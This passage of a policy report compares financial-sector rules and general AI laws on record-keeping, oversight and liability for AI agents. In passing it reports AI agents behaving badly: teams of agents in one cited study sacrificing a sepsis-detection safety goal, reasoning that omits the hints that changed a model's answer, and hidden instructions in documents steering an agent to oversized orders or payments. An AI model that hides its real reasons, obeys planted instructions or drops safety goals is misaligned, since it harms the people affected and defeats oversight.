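Rule 17a-4 also protects records from tampering. A firm must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system that tracks every change and can recreate the original. The rule calls the second option an "audit trail", but this is a history of edits to a record and doesn't include the steps that led to a trade.

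An outside company that stores required records for a broker, such as a cloud company holding its order records, must promise the SEC in writing that it will hand them over. The requirement doesn't make the data vendor keep the calculation behind the $4, because that calculation was never one of the broker's records.

In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA (2025) suggests that firms using generative AI store prompts and outputs, track model versions and consider how to follow an agent's actions. These suggestions would fill several of the gaps, but the report creates no new requirements.

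American regulators can already follow an order from one firm to another. The SEC required the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2012, after the 2010 "flash crash" showed how hard it was to reconstruct a day's trading. Brokers and exchanges report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. When one firm routes an order to another, both report matching identifiers, so investigators can link the two reports. However, the trail starts with the order, so it would include the purchase of 25,000 shares but not the research note or the vendor's price.

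EU securities law requires an investment firm reporting a trade to identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. An investigator would therefore learn that an agent chose the trade, but not why.

### What banks and Colorado companies must keep

In its examiner framework, the OCC treats documentation and auditability as evidence that a bank's controls still work. A bank can have this evidence without being able to reconstruct a particular action. For example, it might be able to show that its $100 refund limit blocked all 200 test requests, but not why the agent refunded $80 to a customer who hadn't complained.

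The framework's data governance component is closer to action lineage. According to Morrison Foerster, it may address the lineage and retention of data, including the new data that prompts, outputs and logs create. But the framework doesn't bind banks, so a bank could delete its prompts after a week without violating it.

Other banking rules do require some records. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. If an agent calculated her income three times and used the last figure, the lender must keep that figure. The lender could argue that it need not keep the other two because it never used them, even though they might show that the agent kept recalculating until she no longer qualified.

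The Colorado General Assembly requires developers and deployers to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years. The period starts when a developer creates the record or when a deployer's consequential decision is made. Developers' records include version identifiers and changelogs. The statute mentions similar records for deployers, but only as examples of what they may keep. It does not mention prompts, tool calls or intermediate steps.

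A refused applicant's rights could make deployers keep more records. She can ask which version of the system the company used and where it got her personal data. If she asks for a human review, the reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. A lender that saved only its agent's final score would struggle to provide that information. However, a lender can give the main factors, such as high debts and a short work history, without recording the order in which its agent gathered them.

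| Rule | Who keeps records | What they keep | Minimum period | Are intermediate steps covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | Six months; financial institutions follow financial services law | Probably some, but the Act does not list them |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokerage firms | Orders, ledgers and business communications | Three or six years, depending on the record | Only if a step counts as a required record |
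| FINRA Rule 4511 | FINRA members | Records that FINRA and SEC rules require | Six years if no other period applies | Only if a step counts as a required record |
| OCC framework | No binding duty | Bank's choice; may include prompts, outputs and logs | None | Possibly, if the bank chooses |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Records needed to show compliance | Three years | Not mentioned |

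### Who could reconstruct the mistaken order

Neither of the two general AI laws would require records of the mistaken order. Trading shares for a client is not on the EU's high-risk list, and the order does not affect anyone's access to a service covered by Colorado's law. The securities rules apply because a brokerage firm made the trade.

| Regime | Records of the mistaken order | Missing link |
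|---|---|---|
| SEC and FINRA rules | The instruction, the order and its execution; probably the price request and reply | How the agent used the price, and why the vendor's agent sent $4 |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | The order's path from the broker to its execution | Everything before the order |
| OCC framework, if a national bank made the trade | Whatever the bank chose to keep | No link is guaranteed |
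| EU AI Act | None | All of them |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | All of them |

An investigator who had the instruction, the vendor's reply and the order could work out what happened, because $100,000 divided by $4 is exactly 25,000. The securities rules therefore work fairly well in this case, even though none requires the broker to record the calculation. But they would not help her find out whether the vendor's agent misread the date of the share split or received a wrong date from somebody else.

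They would also do worse with a less obvious mistake. Suppose the agent received a figure of $40 from one vendor and $4 from another, and wrongly chose the lower one. The broker would have both replies but would not be required to record why its agent ignored the correct one. Similarly, if the research note contained a hidden instruction to buy ten times as many shares, the broker might have kept the original note but not the text as its agent read it.

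### Why the missing links are hard to recover

The evidence is split between companies with different reasons to keep it. The broker has the record of the $4, the vendor has the calculation, and a third company may run the model behind the vendor's agent. Darinor reports that OpenAI's published default is to keep data from its programming interface for 30 days, or not at all for customers with zero-retention terms. If the broker had found the mistake in a quarterly review 45 days after the trade, a model company with that default would already have deleted its copy. The vendor may also be reluctant to hand over records that show it owes the broker $45,000, so the broker needs a contractual right to them before anything goes wrong.

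Shared credentials are another obstacle, because the order system records the same name for the trader, the agent and any other tool that uses the account. The firm can compare timestamps to narrow down who acted, but this becomes unreliable when an agent sends dozens of requests a minute. Rule 17a-3 requires a record of the people responsible for an order but has no separate field for an agent, so it doesn't solve the problem.

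The agent's written reasoning may also differ from what caused its action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to an answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but a firm can't assume that a plausible explanation is complete.

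A firm that saved what the model read can test a suspected cause directly. It could run the same model 100 times on the original input and 100 times with a suspicious sentence removed from the research note. If the agent orders 25,000 shares in 90 of the first runs and 2 of the second, the sentence very probably caused the order. This test needs the same model version and settings. The firm could use Colorado's version identifiers to find out which version it needs, but it may be unable to run that version once the model's developer withdraws it.

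### Standards for agent identity and logging

Engineers have built parts of a solution, mostly by adapting tools they designed for ordinary software.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, deals with shared credentials by defining a token that can name both the program that is acting and the person whose authority it uses. The order system could then record that the trading agent placed the order for the trader. If the agent passes the task on, the next token can also list the earlier agents. Those earlier names are for information only, so the system that receives the token should not use them to decide whether to allow the action.

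Programs can connect entries in different logs by passing an identifier with each request. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines how to do this, and OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of logging tools, supports it. If the broker's agent sent an identifier with its price request and the vendor saved it, the two firms could later match their records in seconds. But the vendor can discard the identifier and start a new one. r00t4dog also warns that passing an identifier doesn't prove that anyone authorised an action or protect the log from tampering.

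Payment companies are working on ways to prove what a customer instructed an agent to do. In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which uses "mandates", digital statements of what a customer wants to buy and within what limits. The customer signs them cryptographically, so a shop or bank can check that nobody has altered them. A similar mandate could have carried the trader's $100,000 limit to the order system, which would have rejected the $1 million order. A mandate wouldn't record why an agent chose a particular product or share.

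Neely describes another approach, AI Passport, which the software company ServiceNow launched in October. It keeps an agent's limits outside the model, such as a rule that the agent may only process refunds under $25. This makes the permission easier to prove, because a firm can produce the setting instead of relying on the agent's account of what it was allowed to do.

Official standards are less advanced. The EU's draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a confidential working document in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. They expect it to cover agents that take many steps, but say the standards only partly address the problem of transparency across chains of companies. A separate draft, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging. In the United States, NIST published a non-binding concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February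 2026, asking how firms could link an agent's actions to a responsible person.

### Which approach captures lineage better

For now, sector rules capture more of an agent's lineage than general AI laws do, mainly because of securities law. SEC and FINRA rules already require firms to keep records for years and protect them from later changes. These rules apply to every order, while the EU's logging duties do not begin until December 2027 and will depend on whether the agent is high-risk. Not all sector rules capture this much, since the OCC's text on agents requires no records.

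The EU AI Act covers more useful records than the securities rules do. The securities rules cover orders and messages, which reveal an agent's steps only when the mistake is simple. Article 12 of the Act covers how the system itself operates, so a strict standard could require logs of each tool call and the data behind it. Even then, Article 12 would not cover agents that trade shares or pay suppliers, and the Act's six-month retention period is short for anyone who discovers a mistake late. Colorado's law requires records to be kept longer, but they are better at showing which system made a decision than how the system reached it.

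Neither approach requires a complete lineage across firms. The EU's written agreements between the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers could include access to logs, and the SEC can obtain a broker's required records from a company that stores them. In the mistaken trade, neither rule would require the vendor to keep the calculation that produced the $4.

The Consolidated Audit Trail shows that a regulator can make competing firms keep matching records. A similar rule for agents could require each firm to pass on a task identifier and keep records of its own steps, with the same retention period for every firm, without sending everything to a central database. This would still be a large undertaking. Brokers began reporting to the audit trail only in 2020, eight years after the SEC ordered it, and the SEC already regulated them all, but a data vendor, a model developer and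 a customer's own agent may have no common regulator.

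## Where the two sets of rules overlap, conflict or leave gaps

Sector rules and general AI laws duplicate each other when both impose the same duty on a firm. They conflict when a firm cannot meet both duties, or when meeting one makes the other harder to meet. They leave a gap when neither imposes a duty. Direct conflicts are rare. Legislators have removed much of the duplication, though sometimes by accepting a sector rule that covers less than the duty it replaces. The gaps are the largest problem in governing agents.

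### How the EU AI Act limits duplication for banks

From December 2027, an EU bank that builds its own agent to assess people for loans will have the EU AI Act's duties as both provider and deployer of a high-risk system. Banking law already imposes similar duties, and the Act lets the bank meet some of its requirements by complying with banking law.

A provider must have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and documenting its AI. Article 17 of the EU AI Act treats a bank as meeting most of this duty if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The bank still needs the procedures the Act requires for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. A deployer must monitor the system in use, and Article 26 treats a bank as meeting this duty if it follows the same governance rules.

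This saves work, but the governance rules are more general than the duties they replace. EU banking law requires clear lines of responsibility and effective processes for managing risk. A bank might claim that a quarterly risk committee meets that standard, even if nobody checks whether its agent has started refusing more applicants from one district. Removing the duplication would then have created a gap, which a supervisor can prevent by insisting that good governance of an agent includes monitoring what it does.

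The supervisor is well placed to insist, because the Act normally makes the national financial supervisor its enforcer when a financial institution uses a high-risk system in direct connection with financial services. The bank in Lyon would therefore usually answer to one body under both laws, although a member state can choose another authority if it ensures coordination. If an online shop that isn't a regulated financial institution used the same agent to approve instalment plans, it would answer to a different authority and could not use the bank's shortcuts.

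The bank must carry out some duties in full. Before it first uses the agent, it must assess how the agent could affect applicants' fundamental rights and notify the authority of the results. It must also tell applicants that it uses the agent.

An applicant refused a loan can demand an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, but only if other EU law doesn't already give her that right. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives it to consumers whom a lender assesses automatically. They can also give their own view and ask a person to review the decision. The directive excludes mortgages, so someone refused a mortgage would still rely on Article 86.

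### The European Banking Authority's comparison

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which develops common rules for EU banks and their supervisors, has compared the Act with banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring and creditworthiness assessments. It published the results on 21 November 2025 and found no significant contradictions, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the EBA told the European Commission that financial services law already addresses key requirements of the Act. The EBA saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected banks to do some work to combine the two frameworks.

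The EBA's comparison of legal texts is good evidence that the Act and banking law do not conflict. It is weaker evidence that they do not duplicate each other, because two compatible rules can still require two separate files on the same agent. The comparison also can't show whether banks apply the existing rules to AI in practice. Linklaters reports that the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found only a few examples of firms that effectively applied data management standards and adjusted them for AI models. If banks have not yet adapted their existing controls to AI, a law that accepts those controls protects applicants less than the EBA's comparison suggests.

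### A mortgage refusal in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law would have treated a bank or credit union as fully compliant if a regulator examined it under guidance at least as strict as the law. The new law, SB 26-189, has no such exemption, according to Cooley. The old exemption might have been of little use for agents anyway, because the federal bank agencies had excluded agents from their model guidance a month before the new law passed, and a bank would have struggled to name equivalent guidance.

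Suppose a nurse in Pueblo completes a mortgage application to a bank on 1 March 2027. The bank's AI agent reads her payslips, leaves out her regular overtime and records her monthly income as $5,500 instead of $7,000. Her debt payments of $2,800 a month, including the new mortgage, therefore appear to take up 51% of her income rather than 40%. The agent recommends refusal, and a loan officer accepts the recommendation on 20 March.

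The nurse has rights under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and, if the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). SB 26-189 also applies.

| Subject | Federal credit law | SB 26-189 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision that the bank uses such technology | None | Required; a prominent public notice is enough | Colorado fills a federal gap |
| Explanation of the refusal | Specific main reasons | Plain-language description of the decision | Mostly duplication |
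| The agent's part in the refusal | Not required | Required | Colorado fills a federal gap |
| Where the data came from | The credit bureau's name, if the bank used its report | Types and sources of personal data, on request | Partial duplication |
| Correction of mistakes | Through a dispute about the credit report | Through the lender | Colorado fills a federal gap |
| Review by a person | Not required | On request, if commercially reasonable | Possible conflict |

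The federal letter would tell the nurse that her debts are too high for her income. That is the bank's actual reason for refusing her, but it gives her no hint that the income figure was wrong. The Colorado notice would tell her how to request her data, which could reveal the missing overtime, and how to have the bank correct it. She can demand a correction to the income figure because it is a fact taken from payslips, but she can't demand one to a prediction or score.

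The bank can meet both deadlines with one letter sent by 31 March. ECOA requires it to write within 30 days of the completed application, so by 31 March. Colorado allows 30 days from the decision, which gives the bank until 19 April.

SB 26-189 lets the bank send a single letter, but the federal notice counts only if it "also satisfies" Colorado's notice requirements. Cooley leaves out this condition when it says that a lender that sends the federal notice complies with Colorado's requirements for the same decision. A bank that sent its usual letter, with no mention of the agent or of the right to a review, would break Colorado's law. A combined notice may include a "brief statement" that the bank used the technology, with instructions for getting more information, but it's unclear how brief that statement can be. The attorney general can settle this in rules, which are due by 1 January.

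The single letter also doesn't help when federal law requires none. If the bank offers the nurse a smaller mortgage and she accepts, ECOA doesn't require a notice of refusal. Colorado might, because its definition of an adverse outcome includes much worse terms that limit a person's access to a service. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog, lists accepted counteroffers among the questions the statute leaves open. A bank whose software produces letters only when ECOA requires them could miss every letter that only Colorado requires.

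Colorado gives other sectors broader exemptions. It treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to a separate state law on unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms, which avoids duplication. It also exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees and most of the work of health providers that HIPAA covers. The exemption for health providers leaves a partial gap, because HIPAA protects the privacy of records but gives patients no right to challenge an agent's decision to refuse them an appointment. The legislature kept one safeguard, requiring hospitals to explain the technology's role when they use it to decide who qualifies for financial assistance.

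### Duties that pull in different directions

Business groups, including banks, told Colorado's attorney general in October that the draft rules could conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. For example, a bank may not tell a customer that it has reported her for suspected money laundering. The statute, SB 26-189, already prevents this conflict, the most obvious one, because it requires no disclosure that federal law prohibits or that would compromise an anti-fraud or anti-money-laundering programme.

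Human review is a more plausible source of conflict. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor calls it "commercially unworkable and counterproductive from a fair lending standpoint". Fair lending law requires lenders to treat similar applicants alike, which is harder when individual reviewers can override a uniform process. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, and 150 people in the first group ask for a review but only 50 in the second do. If reviewers treat every request the same way and reverse 30% of the refusals they review in each group, 45 people in the first group get a loan and only 15 in the second.

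The bank can manage this tension. Many lenders already have staff take a second look at refused applications, using written criteria. The bank can also apply what it learns from one review to people who never asked for one. If the nurse's reviewer finds that the agent ignores overtime, the bank can rerun every refused file that contains overtime pay. Human review would then make the bank's treatment of applicants more consistent. The statute also requires a review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and nobody yet knows how broad that exception is.

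Banks will probably have time to work this out. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", though the Chamber objects that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement.

### Does Colorado's limit on indemnities affect mortgage contracts?

SB 26-189 voids some contract terms that shift the cost of discrimination from one company to another. If a court awards refused applicants $1 million and finds the lender 70% at fault and the agent's developer 30%, the developer owes $300,000. A contract term that makes the lender pay that share is void. Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advises clients to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

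The rule leaves most of Freddie Mac's indemnity, under which a lender covers losses from its use of AI, in force. The statute voids an indemnity only for damages under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, and a typical claim by Freddie Mac would concern a loan that defaulted because an agent overstated the borrower's income. Freddie Mac is also normally neither the developer nor the deployer of the lender's agent. The statute expressly preserves other commercial terms, so a lender can still negotiate for its vendor to pay when the vendor's agent causes a repurchase.

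Freddie Mac's automated underwriting software may create an exception. Freddie Mac supplies the software to lenders, which could make it a developer under Colorado's definition. If a court found that the software had contributed to discrimination, and Freddie Mac used the indemnity to recover its share of the damages from the lender, the lender could argue that the indemnity was void. No court appears to have considered this.

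### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that opposed state AI laws and criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also tied some federal broadband funding to states' AI policies and called on two federal agencies to consider national standards that could preempt (override) state law.

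The order cancels no state law, because a president can't do that alone. Congress has given some agencies limited authority to preempt state law. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That claim is too broad if it means that agencies have no power in this area.

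Congress could override state laws directly, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower measure (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would preempt state laws related to AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Most of SB 26-189 concerns the use of AI, so the nurse's rights would probably survive, but developers' duty to document their systems might not. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

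Courts have so far affected only Colorado's 2024 act, which the state has since replaced. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Companies that operate in several states have to prepare for more than one regime. California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January, and Zweifel-Keegan describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different".

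### Could a national bank ignore Colorado's law?

The National Bank Act gives national banks their own exemption from some state laws. According to McGuireWoods, it preempts state consumer financial laws that discriminate against national banks or that prevent or significantly interfere with the exercise of their powers. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a lower court had applied the wrong test when it exempted national banks from a New York law on interest for mortgage escrow accounts. Courts must now compare a state law's interference with bank powers to the interference in earlier Supreme Court cases. The decision made preemption harder to establish, according to American Banker's *OCC's Gould vows to defend preemption 'as appropriate'*.

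The OCC has kept using its preemption power. In December 2025 it proposed to declare that federal law preempts escrow-interest laws in New York and other states, according to Husch Blackwell's *A Primer on OCC Preemption Determinations*. The OCC's *Preemption of Illinois Interchange Fee Prohibition Act* (2026) announced an order that national banks need not comply with an Illinois law on card fees. CSBS (2026), which represents state bank supervisors, objects that the OCC treated any conflict, however small, as enough for preemption and so ignored *Cantero*.

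The OCC does not appear to have issued an order on any state AI law. But an older OCC regulation lists state requirements for the content of credit documents among the laws that don't limit a national bank's mortgage lending. The nurse's bank could cite that regulation as a reason to leave the agent out of its letter. Under *Cantero*, she could reply that adding a paragraph to a letter the bank already has to send is hardly a significant interference. The right to a human review costs the bank more, so the bank would have a stronger argument against it.

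If the bank won, the nurse's rights would depend on her choice of lender. Non-bank companies make more than half of American mortgages, and the National Bank Act doesn't protect them from state law. Federal credit law would still apply to every lender, but it doesn't cover the agent's role, so preemption would remove some duplicate rules but leave a gap where that role is concerned.

### Technology companies outside the perimeter

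The nurse can complain to a regulated lender, but a person who takes financial advice from a technology company's agent may have no regulated firm to complain to. In the UK, an assistant that only tells people which savings account pays the most interest is generally outside the regulatory perimeter unless it also arranges loans or payments.

The FCA accepts that agents blur both this boundary and the protections consumers receive, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). It is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. In July it called for tougher AI rules as agents spread through banking, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026).

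An agent can do financial harm before it crosses the boundary into regulated activity. Suppose a savings assistant always puts a bank that pays its maker a commission at the top of its rankings. If 100,000 people each move £10,000 into an account that pays one percentage point less than the best available, together they lose £10 million a year. The Consumer Duty does not apply because the maker isn't an authorised firm, and no financial supervisor checks the assistant in advance. The Competition and Markets Authority could still act under general consumer law, which bans misleading practices. It has been able to fine companies directly since April 2025.

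Regulators can sometimes supervise a technology company through the banks it serves. American bank agencies can examine companies that perform certain services for banks. The UK Treasury can designate suppliers that are critical to the financial system, and EU authorities designated 19 critical technology providers in November 2025. These powers depend on the supplier's importance to regulated firms. A company whose agent works directly for consumers could have millions of users and still fall outside all of these powers because it has no qualifying connection to a regulated firm.

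### Agents that cross sectors

Suppose an American asks her personal AI agent to arrange and pay for a knee operation. The agent compares surgeons, asks her insurer to approve the procedure, applies for a loan to cover her share and pays the deposit from her savings. Health, insurance and banking regulators each oversee one of the businesses the agent deals with, but none oversees the agent itself.

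Harm can occur when an agent moves information from one sector to another. A patient's own agent might attach her medical records to a loan application to strengthen it. Federal law restricts lenders' use of medical information, but a lender that never asked for the records doesn't break the rule merely by receiving them. HIPAA doesn't bind the maker of a patient's own agent. The maker may have broken its own privacy promises, which the Federal Trade Commission could pursue, but no health or banking rule required it to keep the agent's health and loan tasks separate.

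Existing general AI laws classify each decision separately, although they apply across industries and so should in theory do better than sector rules. In the EU, assessing the patient for the loan and pricing her health insurance would both be high-risk, but booking the surgeon would not. The agent that passes information between these steps would probably not be high-risk either, because it acts for the patient and makes no decisions about her.

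Albu reports that Britain's FCA and other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which also includes the communications, data protection and competition regulators, recently published a joint statement on personal AI agents. The forum can coordinate its members' views but has no powers of its own, and no health regulator belongs to it.

### Low-risk uses that add up

The EU AI Act, Colorado's law and the OCC's method for sorting risks all classify uses one at a time, so the combined effect of many small risks can go unnoticed. If a bank runs 40 agents and each independently has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in a given month, the chance of at least one such mistake that month is about 33%. If all 40 agents use the same language model, a single faulty update could affect them together, and the bank might go a year without a serious mistake and then have many in one day.

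The same thing can happen across a whole market. Suppose 400,000 customers of one bank each let an agent move up to £6,000 to a safer account. Each permission is modest, and the customer can reverse each transfer. If the agents all react to the same false news report, £2.4 billion could leave the bank within minutes. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion of deposits in one day in March 2023, when customers still decided for themselves whether to withdraw their money.

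Banking law partly fills this gap, although it doesn't mention agents. Large banks have to hold enough liquid assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals, whatever the cause. But supervisors designed that requirement around human customers, and to judge whether its assumptions still hold, they would need to know how many depositors use agents. The only provision in either general AI law that addresses the problem is the EU's requirement that developers of the most capable models manage large-scale risks.

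### Failures that arise between agents

A group of agents can also fail even when each one does its assigned job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine. The team's project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, running most combinations about 30 times.

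In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the software on 100 other synthetic patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of the 100, and the agents could not fully meet both goals.

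Teams sacrificed much more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The pattern changed in a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap in ethical quality and most other models showed smaller ones. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

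Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete software, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Once the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The link was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

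The researchers also tested ways to improve the teams. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the software, worked much better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager, and raised the sepsis score by about 32 points on average.

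The study is limited evidence about regulated firms. It covers only Claude models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal, which many jobs don't require. The agents wrote software rather than treating patients, so a regulator testing the finished sepsis program could have caught the problem before anyone used it.

Its results still bear on how the rules assign responsibility. When a bank, a vendor and a payments company each review their own agent, they are checking each part separately. Within one firm, existing rules can support something like the safety lead. The OCC's framework prompts examiners to look for clear accountability, the UK's senior managers regime makes a named executive answerable, and the EU's draft guidelines treat agents that share a high-risk purpose as a single system, which somebody must assess as a whole.

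Nobody has that authority when the agents belong to different companies. With the building firm's Spanish invoice, for example, neither company can correct the other's software, and neither has a duty to check the payment as a whole. A contract could give one company the job of checking the whole payment and the power to stop it. That would work better than making both companies responsible for the result, since the teams in which every coder was responsible did not reliably do better.

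## The arguments for sector rules, general law and a combination

Regulators, legislators and researchers disagree about who should close these gaps. Some want sector regulators to extend their existing rules. Others want a general law that covers agents in every sector. A combination would set common rules on developers' duties, agents' identities and records, and let each sector's regulators limit what agents may do.

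### The case for sector rules

People who favour sector rules focus on the activity being regulated. A customer who loses $5,000 to a mistaken transfer is equally badly off whether a clerk, a script or an agent sent the money, so a payments regulator can hold the bank to the same standard in all three cases. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve argued in November 2024 against regulating AI as a category, according to American Banker's *Bank regulators have concepts of a plan to deal with AI*. American Banker's *Regulators say they have the tools to address AI risks* reports that her colleague Michael Barr has called the Fed's approach to discrimination "technology agnostic", so a bank that discriminates should get a poor rating whatever the cause.

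The argument from activity is strong for ordinary mistakes but weaker for failures that many firms share because they use the same technology. Barr himself has described one. If many firms rely on a handful of generative models, he warned in 2024, "you'll see herding behavior in the market". Suppose 30 banks use agents built on the same model, and each agent reads a false news report and sells $200 million of the same bond. An examiner at any one bank would see a sale within that bank's limits, but the market would have to absorb $6 billion of sales. Central banks monitor whole markets, so they could look for this pattern. But a foreword to the DFSA paper warns that firms with different direct suppliers may still rely on the same underlying models, and that nobody can fully assess this from within one firm or jurisdiction.

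Supervisors can also examine a firm before anything goes wrong. By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in every routine examination, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters. Examiners asked what technical limits banks had put on their models, how people reviewed the output, and whether banks could shut a system down in an emergency. Colorado's attorney general has no programme of routine examinations and will probably learn about most badly run agents from complaints.

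Access doesn't guarantee results, since the agencies treated these conversations mainly as fact-finding and did not require particular practices. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, bankers report that most banks have no emergency shutdown for their AI models, even though banks are among the most closely supervised companies in the country. Sultan Meghji, a consultant and former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, told the newspaper that an agent can follow one harmful action with a thousand others within 20 seconds. Examiners' time is also limited because many supervisory tasks are manual, slow and prone to error, according to the newsletter writer mhsu2112 in *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*. A defender of sector rules could reply that unsupervised companies may be even less prepared, which is plausible, but the figure covers only banks.

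### Do examiners already have a template?

Patrick Harker, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, favors relying on examiners. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) acknowledges that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules for banks' use of AI, but argues that examiners have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

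Four federal agencies made a similar argument in 2024, saying they already had the statutory authority to regulate AI, ABA Banking Journal reported. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, urged legislators to consider how a new law would affect that authority and to "do no harm".

Meghji describes in a newsletter how a bank could adapt its existing model risk management to AI, which he thinks banks are wrong to treat as "a new category requiring a new committee". The bank would write down criteria for ranking its AI uses by risk, then put the riskiest through its existing validation, monitoring and documentation. Where the old method doesn't fit, perhaps because a vendor keeps updating the model, the bank would record the problem and add a control to compensate. For an agent that approves overdrafts, the bank might rerun 500 past cases after every update and suspend the agent if more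 than ten decisions change.

The best objection is that an agent may be too different from a model for this to work. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics warns against the category error of treating AI as close enough to a model, a piece of software or a vendor's service. It draws a comparison with the years before 2008, when regulators and investors put company bonds and repackaged mortgage securities in the same low-risk AAA category, which obscured the build-up of risk in the financial system. A bank that classifies an agent as a model could similarly check the agent's estimates but overlook what it has permission to do.

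Meghji's method partly answers this objection because the bank has to look for places where the template fails. But a team that has only validated estimates may not think to test whether an email can trick an agent into making a payment.

The OCC published its framework for examiners less than six weeks after Harker's article. The framework gave examiners no new powers, which supports Harker's claim that they already had the tools. But the OCC used sixteen components to explain how examiners might use those tools on AI, so the template needed a lot of adaptation.

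### How quickly sector regulators respond

Supporters of sector rules also argue that a regulator can revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute. One test of this claim is what happened after the agencies excluded agents from their model guidance. Two weeks later, on 1 May, Bowman said that supervisors' approaches needed to keep pace with the technology, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*. The OCC's framework followed on 4 November, 201 days after the exclusion.

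The table compares this with other texts. The Singapore dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore published AI risk management operationalisation handbook*.

| Text | Starting point | Takes full effect | Time | Binds firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC examiner framework | April 2026, exclusion of agents | November 2026 | Under 7 months | No |
| UK Consumer Duty | May 2021, first consultation | July 2023, for products on sale | 2 years 2 months | Yes |
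| Colorado's AI law | May 2024, first version signed | January 2027 | 2 years 7 months | Yes |
| Singapore's financial AI guidelines | November 2025, consultation | October 2028 | 2 years 11 months | No |
| EU AI Act duties for credit and other listed uses | April 2021, Commission proposal | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | Yes |

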